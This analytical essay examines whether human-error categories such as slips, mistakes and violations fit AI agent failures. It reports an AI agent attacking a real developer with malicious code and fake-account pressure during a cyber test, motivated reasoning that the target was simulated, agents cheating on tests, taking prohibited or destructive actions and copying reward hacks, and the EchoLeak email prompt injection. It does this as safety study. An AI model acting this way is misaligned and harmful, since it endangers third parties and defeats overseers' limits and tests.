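In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity challenge that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person to accept it. The attack failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

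At first, this could have been a mistake about who was real. According to AISI's initial technical paper, which Willison quotes, it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The traces contained evidence on both sides. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

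AISI then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. It published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

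After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked under conditions in which they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

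The models' correct answers show that they could identify the attack as wrong when researchers asked, but the answers do not prove a violation, because that knowledge may not have affected the decision to attack. Nobody asks an agent such questions in the middle of a task, and across the models, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An agent may break a rule it knows without considering it, just as a driver who knows the speed limit may speed because he has not checked the speedometer.

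The experiment makes a simple mistake about the facts less likely, because correcting the facts should then have reduced the attacks. In this respect Mythos 5 responded like the people who commit violations in Reason's account, whose behaviour changes little when they are given better information. The researchers also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that Mythos 5 made about the maintainer, all favouring the view that he was simulated. For example, it inferred that he was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Reason's knowledge-based mistakes also include favouring evidence for a first explanation, but Mythos 5 produced more of these invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them.

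In its investigation of separate incidents, Anthropic described two similar problems. One was "biased reasoning" about whether the internet was real, and the other was "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Recklessness is hard to place in Reason's categories, because someone who avoids checking whether a target is real has not simply made a mistake, but may not have knowingly broken a rule either.

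Mythos 5 may not have had a clear rule to break. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had not thought it necessary to tell the models to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The direct prohibition therefore did far more to prevent attacks than 16 pieces of information about the target. Those three attacks are the best candidates for violations, although the summary now contained conflicting statements and the model may have resolved the conflict badly.

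Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. When Mythos 5 held back, the reasons in its trace were usually practical obstacles, while those in Mythos 5.1's trace were mostly harm or the limits of the task. These results suggest better respect for rules, but newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from that.

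### Cheating and the motives for violations

Agents also break rules to pass tests. In a July 2026 study of cybersecurity tests, AISI counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models cheated at least once without being prompted to. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. Concerns raised before acting are much stronger evidence of a violation than an answer to a later question would be.

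The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates include more than violations, because Gray Swan's definition covers both tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one example from Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. If the agent did not realise that anyone needed the file, the deletion was a mistake rather than a violation.

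An agent that cheats deliberately is optimising its score, but this resembles Reason's optimising violations mostly in name. Reason's speeding driver reaches his destination and also enjoys the thrill, whereas there is no evidence in these tests that an agent gets anything from cheating beyond a completed task or a better score. The score could count as a separate purpose, because the user wants working software and not a high mark. Even then, the cheating is more like corner-cutting, or like a necessary violation when the task is impossible within the rules. AISI's July challenge was such a case. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error had left it with no apparent solution, and that AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

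Cheating can spread among agents, as routine violations can among workers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, so they may simply have been continuing a pattern in the text before them. Workers who copy a colleague's shortcut, by contrast, usually have some reason to think they will get away with it.

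The conditions that encourage violations carry over to AI better than the motives do. As on Reason's North Sea platform, it seems to matter whether there is another way to do the work. When Lynch and colleagues allowed models to decline to label a transcript, Opus 4.8's wrong labels fell from 74.4% to 16.7%. Boredom, excitement and the wish to save effort have no clear counterpart in an agent. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours completing the task, which could act as a motive, but they describe their evidence as indirect. People often use the word "panicked" in apologies, so its appearance in the Replit agent's apology is poor evidence that anything like panic caused the deletion.

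## Whether the categories need a system that has intentions

To separate slips from mistakes and violations, an investigator has to treat an agent's written plan, or its behaviour across many runs, as a guide to what it meant to do. A sceptic can reject this with a short argument:

1. Reason's categories classify an act by comparing it with the actor's intention.
2. Machine learning systems have no intentions, or none that anyone can identify.
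3. Therefore the categories do not apply to machine learning systems.

The conclusion that AI failures fall outside Reason's categories follows only if AI systems have no intentions. If they have intentions that nobody can identify, their failures belong to the categories, but nobody can tell which ones. Investigators already face that problem with people, as when a patient's chart shows a wrong dose but not what the clinician intended.

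### The case against mental metaphors

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue against describing chatbot errors in terms borrowed from the human mind. They examine "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", the last in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. They say a metaphor can fail because its source is unclear, because the source is too unlike the target, or because nobody can match the parts of one to the parts of the other. They think "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers disagree about what hallucinations are. Hallucinating requires conscious perceptual experience, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. And hallucinations occur in perception, whereas producing text is a kind of action.

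Pantsar and Fabry do not discuss slips, which do better on some of these points. A slip is a failure of action, so it at least belongs to the right domain, and Reason defines it fairly clearly. The difficulty is whether a chatbot's errors resemble slips. Pantsar and Fabry reject "bullshit" partly because a bullshitter has an agenda and, in their view, a chatbot has none. If they are right, a chatbot cannot slip either, because it has no plan to depart from.

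Some defenders of the "bullshit" label appeal to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Pantsar and Fabry reply that this shifts the question from whether a system has intentions to whether people ascribe them to it. They also reject using the developers' intentions, because the errors to be explained are the chatbot's.

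They would rather call a false answer "inaccurate" or "wrong", and they ask what mental language adds. Reason's mental terms help people choose a remedy. For example, Simhi and colleagues' instruction to be factual helped with questions that the models could answer but hardly at all with the rest, and the word "inaccurate" doesn't distinguish these two kinds of error. However, an engineer could describe the same difference in terms of stored and missing information, without mentioning intentions, so the example shows only that some distinction is needed.

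Pantsar and Fabry mostly assert that chatbots have no agenda. One reason to agree is that a trained network simply maps inputs to outputs. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, resist this inference. They discuss agents that learn by trial and error, have no model of the world, and choose each action by looking it up in a fixed policy. People also act from habit without deliberating, and philosophers still count many of those acts as intentional. Ashton and Franklin cite a legal definition on which someone acts with intent to cause an outcome if they want it, believe the act might cause it, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't mention planning, but it does mention wanting and believing, and the dispute is over whether a policy can do either.

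### A behavioural test of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that researchers can test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome already been guaranteed. More exactly, an agent intended its action to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would not have started the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The car's destruction was a side effect, because he would have started the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway.

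The researchers applied this definition to GPT-4. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added one sentence to the prompt, saying that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended an aspirin, provided the user was not allergic. By the definition, GPT-4 intended its first reply to make the user seek emergency help.

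Some invented numbers show the reasoning. Suppose GPT-4 is pursuing the user's survival, that an ambulance is worth 10 and an aspirin 2, and that each reply secures only one of them:

| | "Call an ambulance" | "Chew an aspirin" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 10 | 2 |
| Ambulance guaranteed | 10 | 12 |

Once the ambulance is certain to come, recommending aspirin is at least as good as telling the user to call, so getting the ambulance was the reason for the original reply. Researchers cannot see how a model values each reply, only that its reply changed. Ward and colleagues prove that such a change reveals the agent's intention if the agent always chooses the best available action and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

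The test shows that GPT-4's advice depended on whether help was coming. Pantsar and Fabry's critique would not lead one to expect this much from a system with no agenda, but the result does not refute them. A thermostat also stops heating once something else has warmed the room, and few people would say it has intentions. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

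The added sentence may also change the model's behaviour for reasons other than guaranteeing the outcome. In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

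A control helps rule out such explanations. When the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user said it, but carried on if the user said "apple". The ambulance example has no such control. One could add a sentence that mentions an ambulance without promising one, such as "I live next to an ambulance station", and check that GPT-4 still tells the user to call.

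A single changed reply could also be chance, so Ward, Yang and colleagues ran the test on large sets of multiple-choice questions in a later paper, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024). In one question, a user had a headache, and the altered version added that the user had already taken a painkiller. A model scored a point if it chose a helpful option for the original question and a different helpful option for the altered one. GPT-4, two Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models had nearly perfect scores, and the smallest models did worst. In a separate set of questions, none of the models consistently chose an unethical means, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get their job, only when the goal required it.

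A low score is ambiguous, because a small model may have the aim but be too weak at reasoning to adapt. GPT-4's result is also partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because GPT-4 wrote the questions.

### Intentions that are not carried out

None of this detects slips, because a slip requires an intention that the act does not fulfil. Ward and colleagues define only the intention with which an agent acts and set aside intentions for the future. Their definition therefore doesn't cover a nurse who means to give a dose at six o'clock and forgets, because there is no act to test.

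Slips cause a different problem for the behavioural test, which can count their outcomes as intended. Reason's physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5. To apply the test, we suppose that the patient is guaranteed to get 5 milligrams, the outcome the act produced, and that the physician knows this. The physician would then not write the prescription and would probably try to stop the drug. The behaviour changes, so the test counts the overdose as intended. The proof linking behaviour to intention does not cover this case, because it assumes an agent that always chooses the best action, and someone who slips has not done so.

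Ward and colleagues' other definition uses the agent's own beliefs about what its action will cause. It gives the right answer here because the physician believed the prescription was for 0.5 milligrams. But applying it requires knowing what the agent believed, which the behavioural version was meant to make unnecessary.

In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The belief-based definition correctly implies that Louis did not intend this death. Like the golfer whose sliced ball bounced onto the green, he got the result he wanted by chance. However, the definition covers only what he did with the car, not his plan to kill his uncle.

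A test for slips and lapses would have to start with the plan. The agent that has to update a database and then email the client might write out both steps before starting. Researchers could rerun the planning stage with a note that the client already has the summary. If the email disappears from the plan, the agent had included it to inform the client. If the agent finished the original run without sending the email, it would have formed an intention and not carried it out. The researchers would also need to show that the plan guides the agent's later actions, for example by editing the plan and seeing whether the actions change. Otherwise the agent may have written a plan it never used, which is one possible explanation of the poker agent's errors.

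Averaging over many questions, as the later tests do, can hide slips. A model that passes on 95% of questions may have slipped on the rest, or may not have had that aim there. To tell which, an investigator needs to examine the individual failure. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) begins to address this with a method for analysing intention after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm.

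### Whose aim sets the standard

One might avoid the problem by arguing that the intention could come from a user, a developer or a training objective instead of the actor. Massaiu noted that Reason's phrase "intended outcome" allows this reading.

A computer can detect some departures from a programmer's intention without having any intention itself. Jakubovic, Edwards and Petricek (2023), who compare programming systems, observe that a computer is not aware of human intentions. But in some programming languages the programmer declares what type of data each part of a program should handle, and the computer checks the code against those declarations.

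Judging an act by people's aims is difficult because different people's aims can lead to different verdicts. CoinRun is a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In an experiment that Ward and colleagues discuss, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This was a failure by the developers' standard, and also by the training objective if that objective rewards collecting the coin, although running right had satisfied it throughout training.

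The run was a success by the agent's own standard, as far as the behavioural test can show. The agent kept running even when the researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course for the coin, so by the same test it intended to collect the coin.

In Reason's terms, the first agent made no error if reaching the end was its aim. The developers made a mistake, because their training levels were an inadequate plan for teaching it to collect coins. If we judge the agent by the developers' aim instead, we can say it failed, but not whether it slipped or followed a bad plan, because we can't infer from their aim what the agent was trying to do when it ran past the coin.

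An outside aim can therefore replace the actor's intention for judging whether something went wrong, but usually not for identifying the kind of error. The exception is a task where the outsider supplies the whole plan, as Sinha and colleagues did when they gave models a list of numbers to add. An observer can then find the step where the model departed from the plan. Calling that departure a slip still assumes that the model was trying to follow the plan, but in such a simple task it could plausibly have been doing little else.

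### Classifying errors without mental states

Another response is to investigate how AI failures happen without attributing intentions to the system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which accident investigators use in aviation. HFACS develops Reason's work on how accidents happen and traces an accident through four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves.

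Ezell and colleagues likewise look for a chain of causes. System factors come from the agent's design and training, and contextual factors from the task, the tools and the information available. Closest to the incident are what they call cognitive errors, which they sort by the function that failed. They illustrate the four types with a coding agent that has to add the payment service Stripe to a web application:

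| Function | What the agent does wrong |
|---|---|
| Observation | Overlooks an existing endpoint (an address where the application receives requests) and plans a duplicate |
| Understanding | Misunderstands subscriptions, so does not realise that it must write code for recurring bills |
| Decision-making | Builds its own form for card details instead of using Stripe's safer ready-made components |
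| Action execution | Leaves out suitable error handling when writing the code |

They stress that, despite the word "cognitive", these are observable flaws in behaviour and do not imply a human-like mental state. This makes the scheme easier to apply and helps identify sources of evidence. For example, activity logs can show whether the endpoint was in the text the agent received.

However, the scheme loses some of Reason's distinctions. Leaving out error handling would be a lapse if the agent had planned to add it and a mistake if it hadn't, but either could count as a failure of action execution. Similarly, the agent may have built its own card form without knowing it was riskier, which would be a mistake, or despite knowing that the project required Stripe's components, which would be a violation. Both are failures of decision-making under the scheme.

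Ezell and colleagues face this problem in a case study of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They write that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the malicious commands from trusted requests, or may have identified them and complied anyway. They list both possibilities under cognitive errors, and say that investigators would need Copilot's logs and reasoning traces to determine the cause. Anthropic's researchers made a similar distinction between an ordinary mistake and a knowing act.

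The scheme still relies partly on intention. Ezell and colleagues define a cognitive error as a breakdown that results in failure to perform "the intended task", so someone has to decide whose intention that is.

An older practice keeps the machine out of Reason's categories. Jakubovic and colleagues follow what they call the standard literature in listing four kinds of error in programming: slips, lapses, mistakes and failures. The programmer makes the first three, while a failure, such as a hardware fault, comes from the system and is outside the programmer's control. This works well for a crashed server, but it would class almost everything in the previous two sections as a failure. Pantsar and Fabry point out that a chatbot's false statements usually don't come from faulty hardware or bugs. Still, if the software around an agent deletes an instruction before the model receives it, "failure"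 may describe the event better than "lapse".

### Errors judged in hindsight

Some safety researchers object to the idea of human error itself. In *Behind Human Error* (1994), David Woods, Richard Cook and their co-authors argued that "human error" is a label people attach after the fact. Knowing the outcome makes the right choice look more obvious than it was at the time, and people come to see an action that seemed reasonable as the cause of the accident.

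Reason shared much of this concern. He warned against inferring a monumental blunder from a terrible outcome, and he traced accidents to conditions that managers and designers had created long before. But he kept the categories, and his definitions partly address the concern. Putting cat food in a teapot is a slip whether or not anyone drinks the tea, because it isn't what the person meant to do at the time.

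The reply works less well for mistakes. To call something a mistake, an investigator has to judge that the plan was inadequate, and often the main evidence is that the plan failed. The CoinRun agent's habit of running right worked on every training level, and looked like the wrong lesson only after researchers moved the coin. Lynch and colleagues judged that GPT-5.5 had enough information to recognise a founder's fraud, but this judgment is open to the same doubt, since the clues are easier to spot for a reader who already knows about the fraud.

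AI developers can reduce this bias more easily than accident investigators can. They could cut off an agent's log just before the disputed action, mix it with logs from runs that ended well, and ask reviewers who do not know the outcomes to judge which plans were unsound.

### Whether AI errors follow different patterns

Even if AI systems have something like intentions, the human categories may mislead because AI errors are so unlike ours. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that people's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge, increase with tiredness and distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance. According to the paper, language models make mistakes at seemingly random times and on any subject, and state wrong answers as confidently as right ones; a model might understand what makes a product profitable and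 then forget what money is.

They offer examples but no measurements, and some later findings count against them. The models that Kim and colleagues tested expressed doubt far more often once the prompt allowed it, so much of their apparent confidence came from the prompt. The errors in Simhi and colleagues' tests were not wholly random, since the kind of prompt affected how often models missed questions they could answer.

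Schneier and Sanders also concede that models' errors resemble people's in several ways. Rewording a question changes models' answers, as it does people's answers in opinion polls. Models tend to guess familiar place names, such as "America", when the right answer is more obscure, which resembles what Reason called frequency-gambling.

Chacón Sartori (2025), in *Architectures of Error*, makes the stronger claim that human and AI errors in computer code have different causes, though they may look alike. He attributes programmers' errors to limited attention and memory, tiredness, bias or gaps in knowledge, and language models' errors to their reproduction of statistical patterns from training data, limited context and random variation in output. He answers the objection that people also rely on pattern-matching by arguing that human cognition has ways of adapting and correcting itself that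 current AI lacks.

Errors with different causes can sometimes share a category. In one of his examples, a faulty script replaces a standard C++ output command with Python's "print" throughout a model's training data. The model then writes "print" in its C++ code every time. The technician who wired the signal box before the Clapham rail disaster had also learned a bad practice and applied it consistently. "Rule-based mistake" is a useful description of both errors because somebody needs to correct the rule in each case, and a reminder to concentrate would not help.

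The difference in causes matters more for predicting when errors will happen. In Reason's account, slips are likely when a person is tired, preoccupied or interrupted. A language model does not get tired, so giving an agent shorter shifts would not reduce its errors, although giving it less text to work through might.

Chacón Sartori also holds that a person can write insecure code deliberately, but a model can do so only unintentionally because it has no intentions of its own. Mythos 5's attempt to slip malicious code into a stranger's project is hard to describe this way. It wrote the code to gain access, and the code needed its harmful features to achieve that. Whether or not the model had intentions in the human sense, an investigator who called the code an unintended by-product of training would miss the difference between this attack and an ordinary security bug.
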